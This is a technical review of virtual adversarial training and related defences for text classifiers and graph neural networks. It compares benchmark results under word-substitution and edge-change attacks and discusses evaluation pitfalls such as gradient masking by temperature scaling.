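TA-VAT helped in all six columns, by 11 to 18 points, without reducing clean accuracy. This is good evidence that resistance to small changes in embeddings partly carries over to real changes of wording, which the small radii gave reason to doubt. The protection is still weak, however. On IMDB, TextFooler fooled the TA-VAT model on about 70% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

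TA-VAT and FreeLB score within 2.5 points of each other, and a score near 30% on 1,000 texts has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. So TA-VAT's stored perturbations and token-by-token limits, which improved its results on clean text, made no clear difference under attack.

Training on adversarial texts did better than TA-VAT against TextFooler on AG News and worse on IMDB. Such training requires the defender to know the attack in advance, whereas TA-VAT needs neither the attack nor a list of synonyms. Several other defences rely on a synonym list, and Li and colleagues had them use a different list from the attacker's. For one of these defences, DNE, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 44.9% with the attacker's list and 28.7% without it, the latter slightly below TA-VAT's accuracy.

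TextBugger's scores don't isolate the effect of changed letters, because it also swaps words. DeepWordBug is a cleaner test because it only misspells words. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran it on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using film-review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes. Accuracy under attack was 20.1% with ordinary training, 24.5% with FreeLB, 26.1% with PGD and 37.4% with training on DeepWordBug's misspellings. So training with embedding perturbations also helps a little against misspellings, at least with FreeLB and PGD, which are close relatives of TA-VAT.

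### A weak baseline may be a badly tuned one

FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by about 20 percentage points under the TextFooler attack on AG News, mostly because it searches further from the original text. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the search radius. They don't name the dataset for this test, but the clean accuracies fit AG News. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Radius | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
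|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Enlarging the radius from 0.01 to 1 more than doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler, with no loss of clean accuracy. PGD had looked like one of the weakest defences in the main comparison, but at radius 1 it would have beaten every method there except FreeLB++. But the effect depends on the attack. FreeLB became slightly worse against BERT-Attack as the radius grew, and in the main comparison TA-VAT and plain FreeLB both beat FreeLB++ against BERT-Attack on AG News.

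The radius isn't the only setting that controls how far the search goes. Each step has a fixed length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps from the original text the perturbation $\delta_t$ satisfies

$$\|\delta_t\| \le t\,\alpha.$$

The radius has no effect once it exceeds $t\alpha$, which is why a radius of 1 gave exactly the same results as no limit. Beyond that point, only more or longer steps extend the search. Without a limit, accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the search eventually reaches points too unlike real text to be useful for training.

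Li and colleagues didn't run this test on TA-VAT. Its 31.0% on AG News is close to FreeLB's score at the smallest radius, so it may have had just as much room for improvement. The smallest radius may not be typical, though. Li and colleagues cite the FreeLB paper for 0.01 as a usual value, but the radii that paper used on GLUE were at least 15 times as large.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, considered two datasets too few and widened the comparison to six datasets and four models. They also attacked whole test sets instead of samples, using TextFooler and TextBugger with the default settings of TextAttack, a widely used library of attacks. TA-VAT did much worse here than in the 2021 benchmark, and far worse than training-time temperature scaling, which takes less computation.

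A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits $l_c$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them by a number $T$ first:

$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. During training, this makes the model's answers look unsure, so the model learns logits that are further apart. Wang and Lin used $T=10$. The table gives their percentage accuracies for BERT under attack. MR consists of film-review snippets, MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and SciTail asks whether one sentence follows from another.

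| Dataset | TextFooler: no defence | TextFooler: TA-VAT | TextFooler: temperature | TextBugger: no defence | TextBugger: TA-VAT | TextBugger: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 41.6 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| MR | 3.9 | 8.3 | 35.3 | 22.8 | 30.1 | 43.1 |
| MRPC | 2.3 | 8.7 | 41.6 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 39.7 |
| SciTail | 44.5 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 | 48.2 |

The pattern is similar for the other models. Averaged over these four datasets and over BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, TA-VAT added 3.4 points under TextFooler and 4.8 under TextBugger. Temperature scaling added 31 points under TextFooler. But TA-VAT matched temperature scaling on SciTail with BERT, and beat it on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. On SIQA, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% undefended, 59.2% with temperature scaling and 62.3% with TA-VAT.

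TA-VAT also made training RoBERTa 4.2 times slower on SST-2, 3.9 times on MRPC and 2.6 times on SIQA, while temperature scaling added at most 10% to training time. Wang and Lin conclude that methods like TA-VAT take too much computation for large-scale training, given how little they gain.

The comparison may be unfair to the embedding-space methods. Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing, another competing method, but used a software library's default settings for PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT. These were five steps of length 0.03, a starting perturbation of size 0.05 and a radius of 1. By the inequality above, PGD and FreeLB could move at most about 0.2 from the original text, so the radius never limited them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that more steps might have raised these scores considerably.

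### Is temperature scaling a real defence?

An attack that edits words one at a time uses small changes in the model's confidence to identify which edits help. If the confidence hardly changes until the prediction flips, the attack has little information to guide its edits. This is a textual form of the gradient masking seen in some image defences.

Training at a high temperature can have this effect. A model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to one of two classes has a gap of about 2.9 between their logits. At $T=10$, the same probability requires a gap of about 29. If the temperature returns to 1 after training, a gap of 29 gives a probability that differs from 1 in the thirteenth decimal place, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. An edit that narrows the gap from 29 to 20 brings the attacker closer to changing the prediction, but the probability still rounds to 1.

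Raina and colleagues demonstrated the problem without any training. They rescaled the logits of an ordinary DeBERTa classifier to make it extremely confident. This can't change any prediction, since the largest logit stays the largest, yet accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. TextFooler also ranked the words in a very different order, with an average rank correlation of only 0.29 between the two versions.

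The attacker can undo this just as easily. Raina and colleagues did so in three steps:

1. Using labelled examples, find the temperature that makes the model's stated confidence fit its actual accuracy best.
2. Run the attack on a copy of the model with its logits divided by that temperature.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original model.

The copy and the original always predict the same class, so any text that fools one also fools the other. The table gives percentage accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under the TextFooler attack, with and without this calibration.

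| DeBERTa model | Ordinary attack | Attack after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Same model, logits rescaled | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| Training at $T=200$ | 56.6 | 26.8 |

PGD with gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients during training, appeared to be one of the strongest defences in the study, but its whole advantage disappeared after calibration. Calibration didn't weaken plain PGD or FreeLB. TA-VAT wasn't in the study, but it belongs to the same family, so its modest gains in the two benchmarks are probably real, provided training didn't make the model overconfident.

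Raina and colleagues defend temperature scaling by pointing to the last row of the table, where calibration removed most of the apparent gain but left the model about 9 points more robust than ordinary training. They suggest that pushing the logits apart moves the model's predictions further from the boundary between classes, and that rescaling the logits afterwards can't reverse this. But temperature scaling doesn't always help. On AG News, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, while with about a tenth of the training data it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%.

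The calibrated results cast doubt on Wang and Lin's figures, because Wang and Lin mention no test-time calibration in describing their experiments. On MR, the Rotten Tomatoes collection that Raina and colleagues also used, Wang and Lin's BERT trained at $T=10$ gained 31 points under TextFooler. In Raina and colleagues' calibrated test, the same type of model trained at the same temperature gained 4.9 points, from 21.0% to 25.9%. Most of temperature scaling's lead over TA-VAT could therefore come from hindering the attack's search. TA-VAT gained 4.3 points on MR, so the two defences may be about equally strong there, although temperature scaling would still need far less computation.

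Li and colleagues had already found a similar effect in their benchmark. SAFER, one of the defences, classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the results. Its accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' logits and 78.6% when it counted each copy's predicted label as a vote. Voting hides small changes in confidence from the attacker, so Li and colleagues used averaging in their main comparison and recommend it for future tests.

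### Why the figures don't compare across papers

TA-VAT's scores of 28.2% on IMDB and 10.7% on SST-2 don't show that it did worse in the later benchmark, because the texts and the limits on the attacks were different. Li and colleagues capped the share of words that an attack could change, because most attacks have no such cap by default and sometimes change every word. Wang and Lin kept the defaults, trained the defences with different settings, and used whole test sets instead of 1,000 texts. The baselines also differed, with undefended BERT scoring 10.3% under TextFooler on IMDB and 6.6% on SST-2.

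Scores can differ widely even for the same method, dataset and attack. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.6% in the 2021 benchmark but 49.9% in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023). That 18-point gap is larger than the improvement Li and colleagues found for FreeLB over no defence. Raina and colleagues and Wang and Lin both report using TextAttack's default settings on the same film-review snippets, but BERT without a special defence scored 21.0% under TextFooler in one study and 3.9% in the other. Comparisons between defences are sound only when one team ran them under the same conditions.

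Bouri and Saoud's 2025 method penalises an upper limit on how strongly each input number can affect each output, which they call the growth bound matrix. A table in their paper lists the method's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler as 90.6%, against 28.0% for TA-VAT. The TA-VAT figure is almost certainly the 2021 result repeated, though it is easy to mistake for a new measurement that confirms it.

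Most of the other rows match the 2021 benchmark to the decimal, including undefended BERT (92.1% clean, 10.3% under attack) and FreeLB++ (93.2% and 45.3%). Three scores under attack differ only in the final digit, with FreeLB at 29.0% instead of 29.4%, TA-VAT at 28.0% instead of 28.2%, and InfoBERT at 19.0% instead of 19.2%. SAFER is listed at 9.5% instead of 39.5%. Bouri and Saoud don't state where the rows come from. Their own TextFooler test used 500 reviews, so every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.2%, and the test can't have produced 10.3% or 45.3%.

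The TA-VAT row is therefore not independent evidence. The 62-point gap also isn't a fair measure of the growth bound matrix's advantage, because the new method was tested against TextFooler at its default settings, while the TA-VAT score was measured under the 2021 limits. The new method's score should also get the check that Raina and colleagues recommend for every robustness test, because the method lost only 1.5 points to an attack that usually removes most of a model's accuracy.

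### What is known about label-free VAT

TA-VAT as tested in these benchmarks uses true labels, and neither benchmark includes a method with VAT's label-free penalty. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* lists six works under virtual adversarial training, but its table gives only their tasks and the level at which they perturb the text, not their accuracy under attack.

The label-free penalty may offer similar protection. It perturbs the same embeddings, and when a classifier is over 90% accurate on a dataset, its predictions nearly always match the true labels. On images, TRADES combined a label-free penalty with a thorough search and beat label-based adversarial training. However, SMART's usual settings would probably do little against replaced words because the radius is so small. Its label-free perturbations have a total length of at most about 0.002 on a typical AG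 News item, and PGD with a radius five times as large (0.01) scored only 2.7 points above undefended BERT under TextFooler.

*InfoBERT* (2020) comes close to a direct test. It uses TextFooler in its experiments and compares its method with SMART and ALUM, another label-free method. But because adversarial training requires a lot of compute, it uses the best results from the original SMART and ALUM papers instead of rerunning the methods.

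The closest thing to a result comes from *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues. They applied 14 kinds of attack to five language tasks and kept only the 4,978 examples that fooled several models and passed human checks. ELECTRA, a strong model of the time, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on the adversarial ones. SMART and FreeLB both improved RoBERTa's score, but only slightly.

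This is weak evidence about VAT. SMART adds a second term to its label-free penalty, so the gain may not come from the penalty alone. Only about a third of the examples come from TextFooler, TextBugger or BERT-Attack, and many of the others add distracting text or rearrange the sentence. The examples were also found in advance by attacking ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, so a defended model may resist them but still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at it. In Raina and colleagues' experiments, the model trained at $T=200$ had 46.9% accuracy on texts that TextFooler had made for an ordinary model, but 26.8% when the calibrated attack targeted it directly.

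## How is it applied to graph classifiers, and does it protect them?

On graphs, VAT perturbs the information attached to each node and leaves the links between nodes unchanged. This improves accuracy on clean graphs when labels are scarce, but it gives little protection against an attacker who changes the links. In *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) attacked the links around 1,000 nodes of a citation graph. An undefended network classified 5.3% of those nodes correctly, compared with 12.3% for a network trained with a graph version of VAT.

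### Node classification and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In Cora, a standard test graph, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has a feature vector of 1,433 numbers describing which words it contains, and it belongs to one of seven research fields. In node classification, a model learns from the papers whose field it knows, often only about 5% of them, and predicts the field of the rest. Graph neural networks do this by message passing, in which each node repeatedly combines its own vector with those of its neighbours. The most widely used kind, the graph convolutional network (GCN), usually has two layers:

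$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_0)\,W_1\big).$$

Here $X$ holds the features, with one row per node, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. Multiplying by $\hat A$, a rescaled table of the edges, replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. This happens twice, so each node's prediction depends on the features of every node within two steps, which together form its receptive field.

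### Why plain VAT weakens on a graph

On a graph, unlike in a set of images, perturbing one input can change the model's output for others. The perturbation computed for one node changes the features of its whole receptive field, and those features also feed into the predictions for other nodes. Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019) point out in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* that training usually processes many nodes at once, so their perturbations overlap.

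Suppose three papers form a chain A–B–C, each with a single feature, and a network scores each paper by averaging its feature with those of its neighbours. At a radius of 1, the worst perturbation for A adds 0.71 to the features of A and B. The worst perturbation for C adds 0.71 to B and C, and the worst for B adds 0.58 to all three. Together, they raise B's feature by 1.99, and the part of the combined perturbation within A's receptive field (A and B) has a length of 2.37, more than twice the permitted radius.

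The perturbations can also cancel, because the sign of each one is random. If C's perturbation is negative and the others are positive, C's score changes by only 0.22, although C's own worst perturbation would change it by 0.71. So the combined perturbation can exceed the size limit for one node while being far from the worst case for another.

### Two repairs

Deng and colleagues propose two versions of their solution, batch virtual adversarial training (BVAT). The sample-based version, S-BVAT, avoids the overlap by picking a random set of nodes at each training step, for example 100, that are far enough apart for their receptive fields not to meet. For a two-layer network, this means at least four other nodes lie on the shortest path between any two of them. S-BVAT then runs VAT's usual search with one round of power iteration and averages the penalty over the sampled nodes only.

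The optimisation-based version, O-BVAT, keeps all the nodes and searches for a single perturbation matrix $R$ that covers the whole graph:

$$\max_{R}\;\frac1N\sum_{u}\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y\mid X_u,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid X_u+R_u,\theta)\,\big]\;-\;\gamma\,\|R\|_F^2 .$$

$X_u$ holds the features in node $u$'s receptive field, $R_u$ is the part of $R$ that falls there, and $\|R\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $R$. Since every node shares the same $R$, the search accounts for overlaps between receptive fields. The weight $\gamma$ keeps the perturbation small, replacing the fixed radius. The search takes ten gradient steps, compared with one for S-BVAT.

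Deng and colleagues ran all three searches on an ordinary GCN trained on Cora. S-BVAT and O-BVAT both found perturbations with a higher average KL divergence than plain VAT did. For plain VAT and S-BVAT, the divergence jumped with the first round of power iteration and then barely changed, as it had on images. For O-BVAT, it kept rising until about the tenth step. Some of O-BVAT's advantage may come from larger perturbations, since it isn't limited to the same radius.

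The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs except for the plain GCN, whose figures come from an earlier paper. CiteSeer and PubMed are also citation graphs, and Nell is a knowledge graph.

| Training | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Random perturbations | 82.3 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 65.9 |
| VAT | 82.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
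| S-BVAT | 83.4 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| O-BVAT | 83.6 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 67.1 |

The ranking fits the argument about overlap, but the differences are small. On Cora, random perturbations improved on the plain GCN by 0.8 points and VAT by 1.3, while O-BVAT scored 0.8 points higher than VAT. The standard deviations across runs were 0.8 points for VAT and 0.5 for O-BVAT. On Nell, neither VAT nor S-BVAT improved on the plain GCN. The training objective also includes the term that rewards confident predictions, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain over the plain network.

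These accuracies were measured on unperturbed inputs. Deng and colleagues also found that training with BVAT lowered the KL divergence under BVAT's own perturbations, which shows greater stability against small feature changes. They didn't test attacks on the graph's edges. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) nevertheless lists the method among the countermeasures to graph attacks.

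### Comparing a node with its neighbours

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, see message passing as a source of fragility. In their illustration, an attacker perturbs the features of three nodes in a four-node graph. The prediction for the fourth node also changes, although its own features are intact, because it receives its neighbours' perturbed features.

Their method, GraphAT, requires each perturbed node to agree with its neighbours. It adds the penalty

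$$\beta\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} d\big(f(x_i+r_i),\,f(x_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is the network's output for a node, $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours, and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are, for example by KL divergence. The search looks for the small $r_i$ that makes node $i$ disagree most with its neighbours. Like VAT's search, it needs no true labels. But a node's output usually differs somewhat from its neighbours' outputs even before any perturbation, so the gradient generally isn't zero at the start, and an ordinary gradient step is enough.

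GraphVAT adds VAT's own penalty to this one, using a separate perturbation. Training then pushes the network to keep a node's output close to its neighbours' outputs under one perturbation and close to the node's own clean output under the other.

Feng and colleagues report that GraphAT improved the GCN's accuracy by 4.51% on CiteSeer, Cora and Nell, with larger gains for nodes that have few neighbours. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that both defended and undefended networks tend to predict such nodes less accurately than well-connected ones.

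The neighbour penalty assumes that linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. This suits citation graphs, since papers mostly cite others in their own field. On a graph where most edges join nodes of different classes, the penalty would push the network towards wrong answers.

### Sparse and dense features

In *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2019) apply VAT to the features without correcting for overlap, which they call the "propagation effect". They focus on which features to perturb. Most of a paper's 1,433 features are zero, because a paper contains only a few of the listed words. Their sparse version perturbs only the non-zero features, which saves computation on large graphs. The dense version perturbs all of them, so it can also give a small value to a word that the paper doesn't contain.

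The table gives accuracy on Cora, in per cent, for different shares of labelled nodes.

| Nodes with labels | GCN | Sparse VAT | Dense VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36.2 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| 1% | 40.6 | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| 2% | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| 5% | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 |

The dense version gained 21 points with 1% of the labels (about 27 papers), but 0.2 points with 5%. On CiteSeer, it gained 12.8 points at 1% and one point at 5%. VAT therefore helps on these graphs mostly by making up for missing labels, as one would expect of a regulariser.

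The largest gains are also the least certain, because accuracy on Cora varied by around ten points from run to run at the lowest label rate. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the radius for each training size but say they used no validation set, so the choice of radius may have favoured VAT.

Dense perturbations did better than sparse ones throughout. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dense perturbations being continuous across the whole feature space. A simpler possibility is that sparse perturbations can't move in the directions in which the network is most sensitive, if these involve words missing from the paper being classified.

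### VAT as a baseline in 2025

VAT does much worse on some graphs in a more recent comparison. In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with one labelled "GCN + VAT", measuring clean accuracy over five runs on seven graphs. Penn94 is a friendship network of students, Squirrel and Chameleon are sets of linked Wikipedia pages, and Film links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. The neighbour counts in the table are calculated from the paper's totals of nodes and edges.

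| Graph | Edges within one class | Neighbours per node | GCN (%) | GCN + VAT (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 74% | 2.8 | 76.68 | 78.22 | +1.54 |
| Cora | 81% | 3.9 | 87.28 | 88.37 | +1.09 |
| PubMed | 80% | 4.5 | 87.38 | 86.83 | −0.55 |
| Film | 22% | 7.9 | 29.14 | 29.14 | 0 |
| Chameleon | 23% | 31.7 | 64.56 | 59.17 | −5.39 |
| Penn94 | 47% | 65.6 | 82.10 | 55.98 | −26.12 |
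| Squirrel | 22% | 83.4 | 50.72 | 27.91 | −22.81 |

The gains on Cora and CiteSeer were smaller than the standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.7 points. A small gain is plausible because Yang and colleagues trained on about half of the nodes or more, and Sun and colleagues found that VAT's benefit had almost disappeared when 5% of the nodes were used for training.

The losses on Penn94 and Squirrel are far too large to be chance. Penn94 has two classes and Squirrel has five, so the networks trained with VAT were not far above random guessing. The table only partly supports the obvious explanation, that VAT fails where neighbours often belong to different classes. Chameleon and Squirrel have almost the same share of edges within a class, but Squirrel lost four times as many points. Penn94 has about twice that share and lost the most.

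The number of neighbours per node fits the losses better. All three graphs with large losses have more than 30, and the two with more than 60 lost over 20 points. Overlapping perturbations could explain this, since each node on a dense graph receives the perturbations of many others.

Which method the row describes is also unclear, because the accompanying text lists GraphAT among the competing methods and doesn't mention plain VAT. If the row describes GraphAT or GraphVAT, the losses are easier to understand, since both methods penalise differences between neighbours' predictions. Both also sum this penalty over all of a node's neighbours, so at a fixed weight the penalty grows with the number of neighbours. Plain VAT only compares each node's predictions with and without the perturbation, and makes no assumption about its neighbours' classes.

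Tuning is a further problem. Yang and colleagues don't report the radius or weight they used for VAT. With a weight of zero, VAT becomes ordinary training, so tuning the weight on held-out nodes should give results close to the plain GCN's at worst. A loss of 23 or 26 points suggests that they didn't tune it separately for these graphs. By contrast, they tested their own method with both random and adversarial perturbations and reported whichever did better on each graph.

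Some of these figures may be unreliable. In the Film row, the entries with and without the penalty have the same mean (29.14) and standard deviation (0.62). Separate training runs would almost never agree that closely, so this is probably a copying error or a run in which the penalty had no effect. The paper also gives the standard deviation for the plain GCN on PubMed as 1.66 in one table and 0.66 in another. The comparison is a reason to tune VAT carefully on dense graphs, but it isn't good evidence that a tuned version would fail there.

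### Attacks that change edges

Attackers on graphs often change the edges. An edge either exists or doesn't, so there is no small perturbation of it in the sense that VAT uses. Yang and colleagues write out what each kind of change does to the first layer of a network. With $A$ for the edges, and $\Delta$ for a change in the edges or the features,

$$(A+\Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW, \qquad A(X+\Delta_X)W = AXW + A\,\Delta_X W .$$

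Changing edges and perturbing features both shift the node's internal vector. But a new edge brings in another node's entire feature vector, while VAT's $\Delta_X$ is small by design. Suppose a node and its two neighbours each have a score of 1, and the network averages them. Adding edges to two nodes with a score of −2 lowers the average to −0.2 and flips the prediction. Without new edges, the three original scores would have to fall by more than 1 on average to flip it.

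Nettack, one of the two attacks that dominate the literature, targets a single node. It repeatedly picks the edge that most reduces the gap between the scores of the true class and the strongest wrong class, according to *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*. It can also alter features. To keep the changes hard to notice, it preserves the distribution of the number of edges per node and restricts which features may appear together, according to *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024).

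Metattack aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph, and *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) also distinguishes it by this aim. Metattack is a poisoning attack, meaning it changes the graph before training, whereas an evasion attack changes it only after training. It chooses edges by working out how each change would affect the network trained on the altered graph.

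Poisoning is a particular problem for any defence that trains a model to be stable. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) left adversarial training out of its tests partly because such training needs the clean graph as its starting point, and training for stability around a poisoned graph might even reinforce the attack. The same concern applies to VAT, because its targets would come from a network that had learned from the poisoned graph.

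### VAT-trained networks under edge attack

Li and colleagues tested BVAT and GraphVAT against two evasion attacks on edges: Nettack and a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses gradients to choose which edges to change. They trained on 10% of the nodes and then attacked 1,000 test nodes. For each node, the attack could change as many edges as the node had, about four on average in Cora. The table gives the percentage of attacked nodes that each network classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

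| Defence | Cora, Nettack | PubMed, Nettack | Cora, PGD | PubMed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 5.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Dropping random edges in training | 6.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Perturbing the first hidden layer | 6.7 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GraphVAT | 10.4 | 9.3 | 20.7 | 16.3 |
| BVAT | 12.3 | 9.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 |
| Training on PGD's edge changes | 10.1 | 8.6 | 45.2 | 62.3 |
| Low-rank filtering | 67.1 | 77.5 | 55.4 | 70.9 |

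Both versions of VAT helped in every column, so stability against small feature changes carries over slightly to changed edges. On Cora, BVAT raised accuracy by 7 points under Nettack and nearly 17 under PGD, but Nettack still caused errors on almost nine in ten of the nodes it attacked. Without an attack, an ordinary GCN classifies 86.6% of Cora's test nodes correctly.

Perturbing the hidden layer did worse than perturbing the features, although it should in principle imitate edge changes, which also shift that layer. This is probably because a shift that imitates a new edge has to be much larger than the perturbations used in training. Li and colleagues tried limits on perturbation size between 0.01 and 0.1 for all three methods. A wider range might have helped, as larger limits did for text classifiers.

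Training on PGD's edge changes protected against PGD itself much better than VAT did. But even though this defence trains on changed edges, it did poorly against Nettack, which chooses them differently, and protected slightly less well than VAT.

Low-rank filtering, which uses no adversarial training, did far better than any of these. It keeps only the main patterns in the table of edges and discards the rest, where attackers' changes tend to show up. It also lowered clean accuracy on Cora from 86.6% to 78.0%. Li and colleagues' own method, spectral adversarial training, combines the filter with perturbations of the patterns it keeps. Its accuracy on Cora was 69.5% under Nettack and 69.6% under PGD. Without the perturbations, accuracy was 66.5% and 56.1%, so most of the protection against Nettack came from the filter.

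These figures may overstate the protection, because both attacks selected edges using an ordinary GCN rather than the defended network. An attacker who knew the defence might do more damage. The figures may also understate the protection, because the attack budget was large. An attacker who can change as many edges as a node has can replace its whole neighbourhood, and the original label may then no longer be correct.

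### Training on the edge changes themselves

Until recently, it was unclear whether adversarial training could protect a network against changed edges at all. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* called this an unsolved question and attributed the reported gains to tricks separate from the training itself. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) then examined why earlier attempts had gone wrong and obtained strong results after fixing the problems.

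The main flaw was that most studies tested models in a transductive setting, where the test nodes and their edges are already present during training and only their labels are missing. If an attacker later changes the edges, a model can use a stored copy of the clean graph instead. Gosch and colleagues prove that this gives perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy, but it is useless on a graph that really changes.

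A network can learn something close to this trick. Earlier studies had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which an ordinary network assigned labels to the test nodes. Gosch and colleagues tested the two separately on Cora and found that self-training produced most of the gain, while adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. When they trained a more flexible network against very strong edge attacks, its accuracy stayed almost constant however many edges the attacker changed, because it had learned to ignore the edges and had memorised which features went with which assigned label.

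This also affects the evidence on VAT, since Gosch et al. list the studies by Deng et al., Feng et al. and Li et al. as transductive. VAT's penalty covers the test nodes, and the target for each is the network's own prediction on the clean graph. That resembles self-training, so some of VAT's small gain under edge attack may come from memorising the clean graph.

In their own tests, Gosch and colleagues removed the test nodes from the training graph and limited the number of changes around each node. Earlier attacks on whole graphs limited only the total number of changes, so they could concentrate them on a few nodes. Most of the nodes they successfully attacked had more edges changed than they originally had. The new attack, LR-BCD, limits the changes at each node to half its original number of edges and adapts to the network it is attacking.

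The final change was to the network. A GCN combines neighbours by a fixed rule, so training can't adjust how much it relies on them. Gosch and colleagues used GPRGNN, which computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k}H\Big),$$

where $H$ holds the processed features and $\gamma_k$ is a learned weight for information that has travelled $k$ steps. If edges are unreliable, training can shift the weight elsewhere. The table gives accuracy on CiteSeer, in per cent, with an attack budget of a quarter of the edges.

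| Network | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| GCN | On edge changes | 71.8 | 56.2 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| GPRGNN | On edge changes | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| Soft Median (earlier defence) | Ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 |

GPRGNN lost 3.6 points of accuracy to the attack after training on edge changes, compared with 23.4 points after ordinary training. The gain for the GCN was about half as large, so the network's design mattered as well as the perturbations. On Cora-ML, another citation graph, the same training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack from 57.0% to 74.4%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

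The changes permitted during training also affected what the network learned. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN without the per-node limit on changes, it learned to ignore most of the graph structure. This made it robust but removed the reason for using a graph network. With the limit, it continued to use the edges.

These results don't transfer directly to VAT. The training uses true labels for the labelled nodes and fixed labels from an earlier network for the others, and its perturbations are edge changes of the same kind as in the test. Still, the results show that a defence for graph networks can do much better than VAT under edge attack if it includes edge changes in training, at least against evasion.

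### Graphs whose nodes carry text

In newer systems, nodes often carry raw text, such as a paper's abstract or a product review, which a language model reads, so an attacker can also alter the text. In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that learn from one set of graphs and then classify nodes on new graphs without further training. They attacked six graphs in three ways, by changing edges, rewriting the text of some nodes, and adding new nodes with their own text and edges.

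Some of the models make predictions with a graph neural network, and others give a language model the node's text along with a description or an encoding of its surroundings. The table shows the average share of clean accuracy that each type lost.

| Type of model | Edge changes | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 18.37% | 8.28% |
| Language model, graph described in words | 3.10% | 21.19% |
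| Language model, graph encoded as tokens | 2.45% | 20.27% |

Graph networks were much more sensitive to changed edges, and language models to changed text. The researchers suggest that a language model can rely on a node's own text when its neighbourhood is corrupted, while a graph network can use the neighbourhood when the text is corrupted. Adding nodes also particularly harmed the graph networks.

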